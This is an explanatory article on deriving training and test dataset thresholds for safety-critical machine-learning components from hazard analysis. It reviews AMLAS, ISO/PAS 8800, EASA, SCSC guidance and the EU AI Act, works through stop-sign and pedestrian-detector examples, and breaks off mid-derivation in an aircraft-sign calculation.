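# Deriving thresholds for dataset balance and completeness from hazard analysis

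## Hazards, safety cases and the properties of a dataset

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. To build one that recognises road signs, developers train it on many thousands of labelled photographs, adjusting it until its outputs mostly match the labels. If the model is used in a car, an aircraft or a hospital, its errors can hurt people. Someone therefore has to decide which examples belong in the dataset, which situations it must cover, and how many examples of each are enough.

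Developers often set thresholds for dataset balance and completeness by habit, such as the same number of pictures for every kind of sign, or at least a thousand of each. Safety engineers can instead start from the harm that the whole system could do, work out how often the model may err before that harm becomes unacceptable, and derive the data requirements from that error rate. Hazard analysis, the starting point, is much older than machine learning, but using it to set a number of photographs is recent and much less well founded.

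### Hazards and the safety case

In a hypothetical example with illustrative figures, a self-driving car has a stop-sign detector, a model that reports any stop sign in the camera's view so that other software can brake. Of the stop signs the car meets, 70% appear on clear days, 20% on clear nights, 7% on rainy days and 3% on rainy nights. The car's designers can tolerate a detector that misses at most 1 sign in 500, a limit they would have to derive from the risk of a collision.

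In safety engineering, a missed sign is a cause of a hazard rather than the hazard itself. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, begins with losses, meaning anything the people concerned would find unacceptable, such as a death or an injury. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. For the car, the hazard is entering a junction without stopping, which does no harm on an empty road but may kill someone if a lorry is crossing. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing component faults such as "brake failure" as hazards, because analysts who do so easily overlook less obvious causes.

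The distinction matters for data because the danger of missing a stop sign depends on the rest of the car. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that, with a similar detector, the camera captures each sign in many frames, so the software that decides when to brake has several chances to register it. A car with a reliable map of stop signs could get by with a worse detector, and perhaps with less data.

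Tracing a hazard to its cause can be hard. In January 2026, for example, a self-driving Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights strobing and both stop arms out, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). In a statement quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Waymo said it had met the school district about jointly collecting data on the buses' light patterns. It had also issued a software fix. Yet most of the violations under review came after November 2025, when Waymo said every affected vehicle had the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The regulator is now examining whether the fix was adequate and what causes the violations. The defect could make cars pass a bus after first slowing or stopping, which suggests that at least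 some of them had detected something. If the fault lies in the decision to set off again, adding more pictures of buses to the dataset will not fix it.

Hazard analysis is the structured search for hazards, their causes, their severity and how often people are exposed to them. Analysts in the car industry rate each hazard in a particular driving situation, such as headlights going out on a winding country road in the dark. The consultancy Kugler Maag, which gives this example, lists three ratings: the severity of the possible injury, the exposure (how often the situation arises) and the controllability (whether anyone can still avert the injury). The glossary *ISO 26262 용어*, which reproduces terms from the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

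In the stop-sign example, severity rises with the speed of the crossing traffic, and controllability is poor if no driver is ready to brake. Engineers can measure exposure by counting encounters with stop signs. Each combination of conditions, such as night with rain, forms a cell, and a cell's exposure is its share of real encounters, which is 3% in this case.

These ratings need to be limited to the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which designers intend a system to operate. The four cells of the illustrative example add up to 100%, so its ODD excludes snow and fog, and the car must not drive itself in either.

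The results of this work go into a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which describes a method for building safety cases around learned components, adopts a common definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of ..." that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The main claim might be that the car stops at stop signs throughout its ODD. Narrower claims support it, such as a miss rate of at most 1 in 500, and these rest on evidence that includes test results and the dataset itself. An assessor can ask why any part of the argument holds, and habit is a poor justification for collecting a thousand examples.

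### Data as a specification

The safety argument has to cover the dataset because the dataset does part of the job that written requirements do in ordinary software. Engineers normally break a system requirement down into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and then into low-level ones, which are detailed enough for a programmer to turn into code without guessing. Nobody writes the low-level requirements for a learned model, because nobody could list every arrangement of pixels that makes up a stop sign half behind a branch. In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, Banks and Ashmore (2019) consider machine learning arguably the wrong tool for safety-related work where developers can specify the exact behaviour. They treat the training data as an abstract form of the low-level requirements because the data, the learning algorithm and the structure of the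 model together determine what the software does.

A gap in the data is then a gap in the requirements. If the photographs include no stop signs on rainy nights, nobody has specified what the detector should do in those conditions, but it will still produce an output. A careful reader can spot a missing clause in a written specification, but finding a gap in a folder of 100,000 images requires counting how many show each condition.

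Banks and Ashmore derive nine areas where engineers need confidence in their training data from seven checks on low-level requirements in DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software. Among other things, the data should match the intent of the high-level requirement, be free of bias, be sufficient, cover sensor failures as well as normal operation, and be self-consistent. Their fictional example is a drone that must detect from its accelerometer, altimeter and airspeed readings whether it has landed on rough ground. If the trial flights did not include certain weather, the operator may have to restrict the drone's ODD until someone collects more data. However, a very smooth landing in wet conditions may produce readings much like those of flight. The designers may then need to add another sensor, because more readings from the same instruments would not distinguish the two.

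A dataset is only partly like a specification, because a model may cope well with conditions absent from its data and fail in conditions that the data contains thousands of times. Hawkins and colleagues therefore claim only that good data must be sufficient to make a model that meets its safety requirements possible, and that it cannot guarantee one.

### Relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy

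*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) names four properties that engineers should check in a dataset, and later guidance has largely kept them.

Relevance is the match between the data and the behaviour the system needs where it will operate. A dataset of only German road signs is not relevant to a car that will drive on British roads, however large and tidy the dataset is.

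Completeness concerns how samples are spread across the conditions the system could meet, and whether suitable combinations of features are present. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of animal pictures in which the background correlates with the type of animal. If every wolf stands in snow and every dog on grass, the dataset can have plenty of each animal and each background but no wolf on grass, and a model can score well by recognising snow. They also ask which inputs a dataset should be complete for. A fly on the camera lens is part of the operating environment, a cracked lens is a failure elsewhere in the system, and a sign doctored by an attacker belongs to a separate adversarial category.

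Balance is the distribution of classes and features in the dataset, which for a classifier mainly means the number of samples in each class. Ashmore and colleagues call this an internal perspective because it treats the dataset as an abstract object, whereas completeness is external because it compares the dataset with the world. Anyone with the files and labels can compute class balance, but judging completeness requires knowledge of the roads. In the stop-sign example, 10,000 pictures with a stop sign and 10,000 without would be perfectly balanced but incomplete if they were all taken at noon in July.

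Balance is harder to separate from a dataset's intended use when it covers features as well as classes. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. That proportion can be measured from the dataset alone, but calling it a fault requires knowing that the model would also serve women. Ashmore and colleagues say that such feature imbalance is easy to detect, but that understanding its effect on a model and correcting for it are open problems.

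Accuracy covers errors of measurement and labelling, including cases with no obvious right answer, such as whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. These errors limit how precisely anything else can be measured with the dataset. If 1% of the labels in the illustrative stop-sign data are wrong, there are five wrong labels for every miss that a limit of 1 in 500 allows, so nobody can tell from the raw score whether the detector meets the limit.

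### Development data and verification data

Developers use development data to train and tune the model. Verification data stays separate, preferably with an independent team, and is used only once the developers think the model is fit for release. Hawkins and colleagues want this data hidden from the developers because a model can learn to avoid a known failure by fitting that one example, without getting better at the wider class of failures it belongs to.

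Development and verification data need different mixes because they serve different purposes. Developers need enough examples of everything the model must handle, while testers need data that helps them find where it fails, which Hawkins and colleagues call "testing the models to breaking point". Their example of a useful test combines high beam, fog, rain, ice and an oncoming vehicle on the wrong side of the road, a scene within the ODD that a dataset of normal driving would hardly ever include. A verification set may therefore contain a larger share of rainy nights than normal driving does. Testers then have to weight each cell's miss rate by its exposure to estimate the real-world miss rate, rather than use the raw score.

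The closely connected group of researchers behind this guidance has not settled how far this freedom goes. Paterson and colleagues write that verification data "does not need to be balanced or complete". Hawkins and colleagues expect all the datasets to meet the data requirements, including completeness and balance, and Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Sufficiency of training data*, likewise ask for verification data with the desired properties. Giving up balance seems harmless, since weighting can correct for it, but leaving a required cell empty is more serious, because a test set without rainy nights provides no direct evidence about them.

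### Three conventions and what they assume about harm

A short formula helps to show what the habitual limits take for granted. Let a cell's severity weight be the harm that a miss there is likely to cause, relative to a miss elsewhere. Then:

expected harm per sign = the sum, over all cells, of exposure × miss rate × severity weight

Equal class sizes are the most familiar convention. In their worked example, Paterson and colleagues require the same number of samples for every road sign in the British highway code. They do this by merging the rare wildlife warnings into a single class and discarding surplus speed-limit signs, so the balance depends partly on how the classes are defined. The convention has a sound technical motive, since if only 1 picture in 100 contained a stop sign, a model that never reported one would be 99% accurate. But equal sizes treat all classes as equally important,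 as though missing a stop sign did no more harm than missing a warning about deer. Hawkins and colleagues observe that even mistakes about the same sign differ in severity, since reading a 40 mph limit as 70 is worse than reading it as 30. The rule also doesn't address balance among the cells within a class. Paterson and colleagues treat equality as an ideal, and in practice ask for enough samples of each class to meet the safety requirements.

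Sampling in proportion to real use would split 10,000 stop-sign pictures into 7,000 from clear days, 2,000 from clear nights, 700 from rainy days and 300 from rainy nights. This is useful because the score on such a set estimates the miss rate on the road. However, that miss rate is proportional to expected harm only if every cell has the same severity weight. Suppose, again for illustration, that the detector misses 1 sign in 1,000 in three of the cells and 1 in 30 on rainy nights. Its overall miss rate is 0.97 × 0.001 + 0.03 × 0.033, or about 1 in 508, and it passes. If a miss on a rainy night does more harm than one on a clear day, expected harm is higher, but the overall miss rate stays the same.

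A round minimum count, such as 1,000 pictures per cell, at least keeps rare cells in the dataset. Using one assumes that every cell is equally dangerous and equally hard, and that 1,000 pictures suit the error rate in question. The minimum stays the same whether a missed sign would lead to a dented bumper or a death. Some cells would also take a lot of driving to fill. At 3% exposure, a car on ordinary drives would have to pass about 33,000 stop signs to photograph 1,000 of them on rainy nights.

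Any of these conventions may produce a sensible number, but none takes the tolerable error rate as an input, so a developer cannot use the convention to show an assessor why the number is sensible.

### The order of the derivation

A derivation from hazard analysis starts with that rate. The number of test examples comes first because it can be calculated statistically from the rate. The amount of training data needed also depends on the model, and developers need the tests to judge whether they have enough.

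1. Work out the tolerable error rate, the highest rate of a given model error that keeps the system's risk acceptable. In the illustrative example this is 1 missed sign in 500.
2. Decide which data is relevant to the task, the sensors and the ODD, and divide the ODD into cells.
3. Measure coverage, the share of the required cells that the dataset contains, and decide which gaps to fill and which to exclude from the ODD.
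4. Set the test counts: how many verification examples each cell needs before a good result supports the claimed error rate.
5. Set the training counts: how many development examples each cell needs for the model to reach that rate, given how hard the cell is and how much harm an error there would do.

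## What safety guidance and standards ask of a dataset

Several organisations have published guidance on data for safety-related systems. They broadly agree that developers should first analyse the hazards, then use them to set requirements on the model, and then use those to set requirements on the data. They also want developers to explain in writing why they believe the data is good enough. They offer much less guidance on how to use a tolerable error rate to calculate the amount of data needed.

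### The chain of requirements in AMLAS

AMLAS, from the University of York, has six stages: scoping the safety work, setting requirements for the model, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Data comes third, so a team should know what its model has to achieve before it specifies a dataset.

Outside AMLAS, engineers first analyse the hazards of the whole system and decide how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues treat these conclusions as an input to AMLAS. They suggest basing the acceptable level of risk on the performance of an existing system, existing standards, or the views of experts and users who know the setting well. In the example of the car with the stop-sign detector, the resulting system safety requirement might limit how often the car enters a junction without stopping.

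Safety engineers then allocate part of that requirement to the detector, allowing for anything else that could catch a missed sign, such as a map or an attentive driver. The detector's requirement would apply equally to a hand-programmed detector, so the next step is to translate it into requirements that developers can test on a model. Hawkins and colleagues insist on requirements for both performance, such as a miss rate of at most 1 in 500, and robustness, which means maintaining that performance as conditions vary. A robustness requirement lists the conditions and their ranges, for example rain from none to heavy. Domain experts review these requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them, to check that the system would be safe.

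The team writes its data requirements only after that, and they must cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For the completeness requirement, the team can reuse the list of conditions from the robustness requirement. This saves work, but any condition the team missed earlier will probably be missing from the data requirements too.

Two documents then matter most. In the data requirements justification report, the team explains why data that met the requirements would make it possible to build a safe enough model. After collecting the data and logging decisions such as the use of simulated images, the team records in the data validation results whether the data meets the requirements.

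### How the data argument splits

Hawkins and colleagues draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which broad claims branch into narrower ones until each rests on evidence. The top claim in the data argument is that the data used to develop and verify the model is sufficient. Two claims support it, first that the data requirements are adequate and second that the data satisfies them. The second splits into four claims, one each for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and the validation results provide the evidence for all four.

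The number itself has to be defended under the claim that the requirements are adequate. If the stop-sign team asks for 1,000 pictures in each of its four cells, validation consists of counting them, and the completeness claim holds once every cell reaches 1,000. The justification report has to show that 1,000 was the right number to ask for. Hawkins and colleagues suggest expert review and statistical analysis for this report but don't specify which analysis. A team could write that its experts consider 1,000 pictures adequate, and it would then have evidence under every claim in the diagram. An assessor could still object, but would find little in AMLAS to support the objection.

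According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's web page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the University of York also distributes a prototype drawing tool that creates the safety case automatically as users work through the method's stages. The team still has to supply the reasons that go into the safety case.

Hawkins and colleagues accept that most real datasets will have gaps. In one of their examples, a system sorts road signs into 43 classes, in seven kinds of weather, at seven times of day and with eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might find no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The team would then have to fill the gap or explain why it is not a problem. Similarly, if rare classes stay rare, the team must note the imbalance and justify using the data anyway. In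 practice, AMLAS therefore depends heavily on the quality of these explanations.

Internal testing is a safeguard against bad guesses about training data, because the team goes back to an earlier stage if a candidate model fails. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model that makes more mistakes in bright sunlight, which might lead the developers to collect more sunlit images. Testing can therefore reveal a shortage of training data before release, provided that the test data contains enough sunlit images. A shortage of test data has no such safeguard, because a cell with too few tests may produce no failures.

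### ISO/PAS 8800 and the dataset lifecycle

The car industry has its own specification, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (ISO, December 2024), which extends two older standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough. A detector that misses signs in the rain usually falls under ISO 21448, since nothing in it has broken.

Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 gives a dataset its own lifecycle, running from safety analysis and requirements through design, implementation, verification and validation to maintenance. Safety analysis takes up about six of the clause's roughly fifteen pages, and dataset design about one. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide published by BSI, the British standards body, lists the clause's requirements and applies them to a road-sign detector.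 According to the guide, developers must look for shortcomings in the dataset, identify their root causes and assess whether they could make the AI system violate a safety requirement. The dataset requirements must address those shortcomings and specify countermeasures. Developers must also be able to trace the dataset requirements to the AI system's safety requirements, and revise the dataset if problems emerge on the road.

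ISO/PAS 8800's approach to data is closer to hazard analysis than AMLAS's data stage is. An AMLAS team starts with four desirable properties and decides what the data must satisfy for each. A team following ISO/PAS 8800 also asks what could be wrong with the data and what would happen as a result. In the stop-sign example, the team might note that the dataset has few pictures of rainy nights, so the detector could miss more than 1 sign in 500. The remedy would be to collect more pictures or exclude rainy nights from the ODD.

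The passage on "Metrics, measurements and threshold design" takes up about a page of clause 9, which covers how to derive safety requirements for the AI system. Its position suggests that the thresholds are for the system's performance, such as a miss rate, rather than for the number of images. The traceability requirement then has to connect clause 9 to the clause on data. But a trace only shows which safety requirement a data requirement came from. A team can link "1,000 images per cell" to "at most 1 miss in 500" without showing that 1,000 images are enough.

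In the BSI example, Hawkins asks for equal numbers of each sign, without deriving equality from a hazard, and for images of every viable combination of six environmental features. Those features have 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 if each must appear with all 43 kinds of sign in the original dataset. The dataset had only about 52,000 images, so with one sign per image, at least 30% of the combinations would have been missing. Some may not be viable, which would reduce the shortfall. Hawkins reports that synthetic images made up for a shortage of heavy-rain images, but does not say how many would have been enough.

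The example also does not test either method independently. Hawkins, AMLAS's lead author, uses its four data properties in the example, and Paterson and colleagues list ISO/PAS 8800 among the industry guidance that AMLAS has supported.

### Aviation, data safety and European law

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants test data to cover the whole ODD with the "necessary level of completeness and representativeness". A company therefore can't test a system only in fine weather if it will also fly in cloud. But this wording doesn't specify the level, so an applicant for approval still has to work out what level is necessary and why.

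Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. A test set of 100 stop signs that matches the real exposures has only three from rainy nights, far too few to check a limit of 1 miss in 500. Adding several hundred rainy-night signs would make the set less representative, so the testers would again have to weight the results. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation (NPA 2025-07) on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and on ways for applicants to show that they comply.

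*Data Safety Guidance* (2026), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network, covers a much wider range of data, from the layout of railway signals to images for training a tumour detector. Its first volume sets out what an organisation must do to claim conformance. The organisation must define data safety requirements that address the data's contribution to hazards, preserve the intent of those requirements as it breaks them down, and satisfy them. It must also deal with hazards that arise from how the system uses data, and keep all this up to date as the system changes. Finally, the confidence it establishes must be in proportion to the data's contribution to risk.

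Proportionality is the principle most relevant to thresholds, and SCSC applies it through data safety assurance levels. These indicate how rigorously a team should demonstrate that its data has the right properties. A higher level requires stronger evidence, but the first volume does not convert levels into numbers of examples. A separate volume gives advice on assigning levels, machine learning and rare events. SCSC also requires organisations to establish how much data-related risk their stakeholders will accept, and to consider how missing or hidden data could affect safety.

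Combining this guidance with AMLAS requires care with terms. SCSC lists 24 properties of data, including completeness, which it defines as having nothing missing or lost. A hospital database with no missing records could meet that definition and still include hardly any women. Balance is not on the list, though SCSC does not present the list as exhaustive. The closest property to a rule about quantity is "Goldilocks", which means having neither too much data nor too little, but it doesn't specify how much is right for a training set. SCSC illustrates it with a failed transceiver that filled a data link with random noise, some of which passed for valid messages.

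The overlap in authorship extends to SCSC, which adapted most of its principles from earlier software safety work by Hawkins and others. Agreement between AMLAS, the BSI example and SCSC is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three unrelated groups would be.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to use training, validation and testing data that is relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the system's intended purpose. Providers must also assess how much data they need and identify gaps that would prevent compliance. The Article does not set a numerical threshold for sufficient representativeness.

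Article 10 would not directly bind the maker of the stop-sign detector. The Act exempts AI in road vehicles and aircraft from most of its requirements where other EU safety laws cover those products, although the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Article 10 applies directly to high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. Its original start dates were 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the current text of the law may now give different dates.

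### Giving riskier inputs more of the data

An older proposal ties the contents of a dataset more closely to harm. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) adapt the software part of ISO 26262 to machine learning. They ask for a dataset that covers the range of possible inputs, with higher-risk inputs better represented so that the model makes fewer errors on them. The usual conventions, such as equal class sizes, don't adjust coverage for risk.

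The idea is appealing but hard to apply, partly because risk combines severity with probability. Suppose that a missed stop sign does five times as much harm on a rainy night as on a clear day. Each rainy-night encounter is then riskier, which is a reason to give rainy nights more than their 3% share of the data. But if the miss rates are equal, clear days still account for more of the total harm, since 70% × 1 is much larger than 3% × 5. Salay and Czarnecki do not specify whether to compare risk per encounter or total harm, or how much extra data a given difference in risk justifies. They also assume that better representation will reduce errors, which may not be true if the sensor cannot distinguish two situations, as with Banks and Ashmore's drone.

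Salay and Czarnecki look to the safety requirements and their Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a scale from A to D on which D marks the highest risk, for the limit on errors. In ISO 26262, however, the ASIL determines how rigorous software development should be, including which testing techniques to use and which documents to produce. It does not set an error rate. Programmers can in principle fix every error they find in ordinary software, so Salay and Czarnecki interpret the standard to mean that each failed test is serious at every level. Learned models, however, normally fail some tests. The industry therefore had a well-established way to grade software by risk, but the grades did not include error rates that a developer could use to size a dataset.

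Salay and Czarnecki also argue that a set of examples is too weak to serve as a specification because it covers only a finite number of cases. They want developers to add general rules where possible, such as that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall. Developers can use these rules to check labels and to find boundary cases missing from the dataset. The rules reduce how much the dataset has to specify, but they do not determine how large it must be.

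| Document | What needs justifying | Who has to justify it | Number or formula for the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS (Hawkins and colleagues) | Why data that meets the requirements would make a safe enough model possible, and why any gaps are acceptable | The team building the safety case | None in the requirements; figures appear in examples |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | How the dataset requirements relate to the safety requirements and deal with shortcomings in the data | The developer of the vehicle's AI system | None among the data requirements that Hawkins lists; a passage in another clause covers threshold design |
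| EASA's test-data demand | Why the test data covers the whole ODD well enough | The applicant for approval | None for the "necessary level" |
| SCSC guidance, first volume (SCSC) | The assurance levels, and any data safety requirement not fully met | The organisation claiming conformance | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Why the data is relevant, representative and complete enough for its purpose | The provider of the high-risk system | None |
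| Salay and Czarnecki | Why coverage is adequate, with higher-risk inputs better represented | The developer of the vehicle's software | A direction (more coverage for higher risk), but no formula |

### Could a general document set the numbers?

ISO considers it "not possible" to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because vehicles use AI in many ways with very different safety requirements, and the technology is changing quickly. It instead concentrates on principles for building a separate safety argument for each project, and leaves hazard analysis to other standards.

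This is a convincing argument against fixed counts. A universal minimum of 1,000 images per cell might be more than necessary for a car with a reliable map of stop signs and dangerously low for a car without one.

It is a much weaker argument against a formula. A general document could tell developers to start from the tolerable error rate and a chosen confidence level, and calculate how many test examples would support a claim about each cell. The basic statistics are the same for stop signs, runway lights and tumours, so each project could use the same method with its own figures.

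General standards also include numerical targets where engineers have found them useful. For the most demanding safety goals, ISO 26262 suggests a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. This target applies to many kinds of vehicle functions and doesn't dictate the design that achieves it. Setting a target is easier for hardware, because manufacturers have long records of how often components fail. But a standard for learned models could also state a tolerable failure rate and leave the size of the dataset to be calculated.

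ISO's defence is stronger for training data. The number of pictures a detector needs to learn to detect signs on rainy nights depends on the model's design, what it has already learned and how hard the signs are to see, so no committee could work it out in advance for every system. A committee could, however, require developers to measure how the error rate changes as they add data and to explain why they stopped adding it.

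The formula is also missing partly because no agreed one exists, which is a more basic obstacle than variety. Paterson and colleagues list several questions that remain open after years of work on AMLAS, including how to define precise metrics for a model's safety requirements and how to justify the desired properties of data from a safety perspective.

A standard could still require developers to state the tolerable error rate, the exposure and severity weight of each cell, and the confidence they expect from testing. If the justification report included these figures, an assessor could redo the calculation for the test data and check whether 1,000 images per cell was anywhere near enough.

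## From a hazard to a tolerable error rate

Suppose the designers of the illustrative car will accept one unhandled missed stop sign per 100,000 miles. A miss is unhandled if nothing else in the car compensates and the car enters the junction without stopping. To justify the figure, they would have to estimate how often such an entry ends in a collision and how severe the injuries would be, or compare the car with other drivers. Paterson and colleagues suggest a careful and competent human driver as the benchmark.

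The limit for the detector follows in four steps, all with illustrative figures:

1. The car meets 50,000 stop signs in 100,000 miles, so it may have 1 unhandled miss in 50,000 signs, or 2 in 100,000.
2. The car also carries a map of stop signs, which lacks 1 sign in 100.
3. If the map and the camera fail independently, both miss a sign at a rate of 1/100 × the camera's miss rate.
4. Setting this equal to 2 in 100,000 gives a camera miss rate of 2 in 1,000, or 1 in 500.

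Without the map, the camera could miss only 1 sign in 50,000. The limit also depends on where the car drives. In a city with twice as many stop signs per mile, the same tolerance per 100,000 miles would give a limit of 1 in 1,000 with the map.

### When the map and the camera fail together

The third step is the weakest because it assumes that the camera does no worse on signs missing from the map than on other signs. But a map is most likely to lack new signs and temporary ones at roadworks, which may stand in odd places or behind machinery.

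Suppose the camera misses 1 in 50 of the unmapped signs. The camera and the map then both fail on 1/100 × 1/50, or 1 in 5,000, of all signs, which means ten unhandled misses per 100,000 miles instead of one. The camera could still meet its overall limit of 1 in 500, because unmapped signs are only 1% of the total. In the worst case, every sign the camera misses is also unmapped, and a camera that just met the limit would cause 100 unhandled misses per 100,000 miles.

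A single positioning error could also disable both the map and the camera if the car used its estimated position to look up signs and to choose which part of the image to search. If that happened at 1 sign in 100,000, it would use up half the tolerable rate, and the camera's limit would tighten to 1 in 1,000. At 2 in 100,000, it would use up the whole rate, and no number of extra photographs would help.

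The team therefore needs to test the detector on signs missing from the map, as well as on a sample of all signs. A dataset collected by driving to mapped signs would contain none of the missing ones.

### AMLAS's requirements for a stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues describe similar steps, from a permissible number of misses per 1,000 miles to a probability of missing any one sign, but don't give figures for them. They then set requirements for individual video frames:

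- The detector must correctly detect stop signs on the car's planned path in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres.
- The probability of reporting a stop sign that does not exist must be less than 1% in each frame.
- The detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The detection distance has to be long enough for the car to stop comfortably from its top speed, even with its worst braking on a bad road. The position requirement matters on a motorway, for example, where an error in a sign's position could make the car stop on the main carriageway for a sign that applies only to the exit.

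It is unclear how the 95% figure relates to a miss rate per sign. If it applies to each sign separately, a detector that passes can't miss any sign completely. If testers pool the frames from all the signs, the effect depends on how the misses are distributed. Scattered misses would do little harm, because the detector would still find every sign in most frames. But if it missed some signs in every frame, it could overlook 1 sign in 20 and still pass, a miss rate 25 times the illustrative limit.

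Paterson and colleagues then translate all three requirements into one for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

### Tracing a pooled score back to a hazard

Mean average precision combines two quantities. Recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. The detector attaches a confidence score to each report, and engineers choose how high the score must be for the report to count. Lowering this threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, give the standard formula, which covers every level of recall from 0 to 1:

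average precision = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR

Here P(R) is the precision at recall R. The mean is over object types, so for stop signs alone it equals the average precision.

Two hypothetical detectors can both have an average precision of 0.90 but create different hazards. The first finds 90% of the signs with no false reports but misses the other 10% at every threshold. It breaks the 95% requirement and could send the car through a junction. The second finds every sign, but 10% of its reports are false at every threshold, so it could make the car brake unnecessarily. An assessor who saw only the average precision could not tell which hazard to worry about.

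The score also depends on the balance of the test set. Suppose half the test images contain a stop sign. If the detector that finds every sign has a precision of 0.90, it raises a false alarm in about 11% of the images without a sign, far above the 1% limit. At the same false alarm rate, if only 1 image in 100 contained a sign, as might happen on a real drive, more than nine in ten of its reports would be false.

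Average precision also doesn't match the position requirement. It counts a detection as correct only if the predicted box overlaps the labelled box enough, commonly by at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. A box one metre to the side of a sign 75 centimetres wide would not overlap it, so it would count as an error, although the position requirement allows 1.2 metres. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) makes the related criticism that standard measures treat many kinds of position error alike, even though placing an obstacle's near side too far away is especially dangerous.

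Published results suggest that a detector's precision can be a poor guide to its safety. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares ordinary measures with a safety score that penalises a detector for missing objects the car might hit, especially at high speed. In one set of results, the detector YOLOv3 had a precision of 0.82 but a safety score of 0.14. In another, its precision was lower, at 0.59, but its safety score was higher, at 0.48.

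A pooled score of 0.90 therefore can't be traced to any single hazard. Paterson and colleagues partly recognise this. They write that a single value can rarely serve as a safety threshold, and they require the team to show that the three original requirements hold. They also compare candidate models on missed and false detections separately. Once a safety case contains those separate results, the pooled score adds little.

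*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more traceable approach. It starts with a limit on the probability of a crash caused by perception errors, and divides that limit among combinations of a driving scenario and an error pattern. One combination is a car waiting to turn left whose detector misses an oncoming vehicle for several frames. Engineers then estimate how often the scenario arises and how often the error pattern occurs under different perception conditions. The final measures are specific, such as how often the detector misses an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames. This takes more work than computing average precision, because engineers have to find out which sequences of errors would cause a crash. But an assessor can multiply the rates back together and compare the result with the original limit.

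### Braking distance at a pedestrian crossing

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) start from the requirement that a car must stop at a crossing if someone is crossing. They conclude that the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away. It may miss a pedestrian in no more than 1 frame in 5, and must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their actual position.

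To justify the distance, Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking on a damp road reduces speed by about 20 km/h per second, and say that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop. But at that rate the car stops in three seconds, at an average speed of 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second), so it travels only about 25 metres. The other 25 metres would cover a delay of about 1.5 seconds before braking starts. Such a delay may be reasonable, since the software has to confirm the detection and the brakes have to respond, but Gauerhof and colleagues do not mention one. A car travelling at 60 km/h for three seconds without braking would also cover 50 metres, so they may have forgotten to account for the car slowing down.

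The difference matters for the data because small pedestrians are much harder to detect. An engineer who took 50 metres to be the braking distance alone might add 25 metres for the delay and require detection at 75 metres, where pedestrians look a third smaller. For unobstructed pedestrians 50 to 75 pixels tall, Gauerhof and colleagues measured an average miss rate of 47% across a range of false-alarm rates, compared with 8% for those 100 to 200 pixels tall.

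The limit of 1 frame in 5 is based instead on the next component, which ignores changes that last a single frame and so can tolerate occasional misses. Neither this limit nor the one on distance is derived from a tolerable number of collisions. Salay and colleagues call the example compelling but say that it offers no general way to connect requirements on the car with requirements on the detector. Shahbeigi and Hawkins's (2025) survey of the field, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, also found few concrete methods for making that connection.

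### From an aircraft safety objective to a single image

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses an explicit probability calculation to connect a hazard to a tolerable error rate. Its example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera feeds images to a neural network, and further software decides whether enough of them show a sign.

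Aviation guidance requires lower failure rates for more severe effects. Pilots are supposed to watch for the signs themselves, so an earlier safety assessment rated a failed warning as minor, which allows 1 failure in 1,000 flight hours. That assessment allocated 4 failures in 10,000 flights to missed signs, then halved the figure because an average flight encounters two signs. The learned component is therefore allowed 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations.

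The software examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6, so it takes 7 misses to lose the warning. If each image has the same miss probability p, and misses are independent, then:

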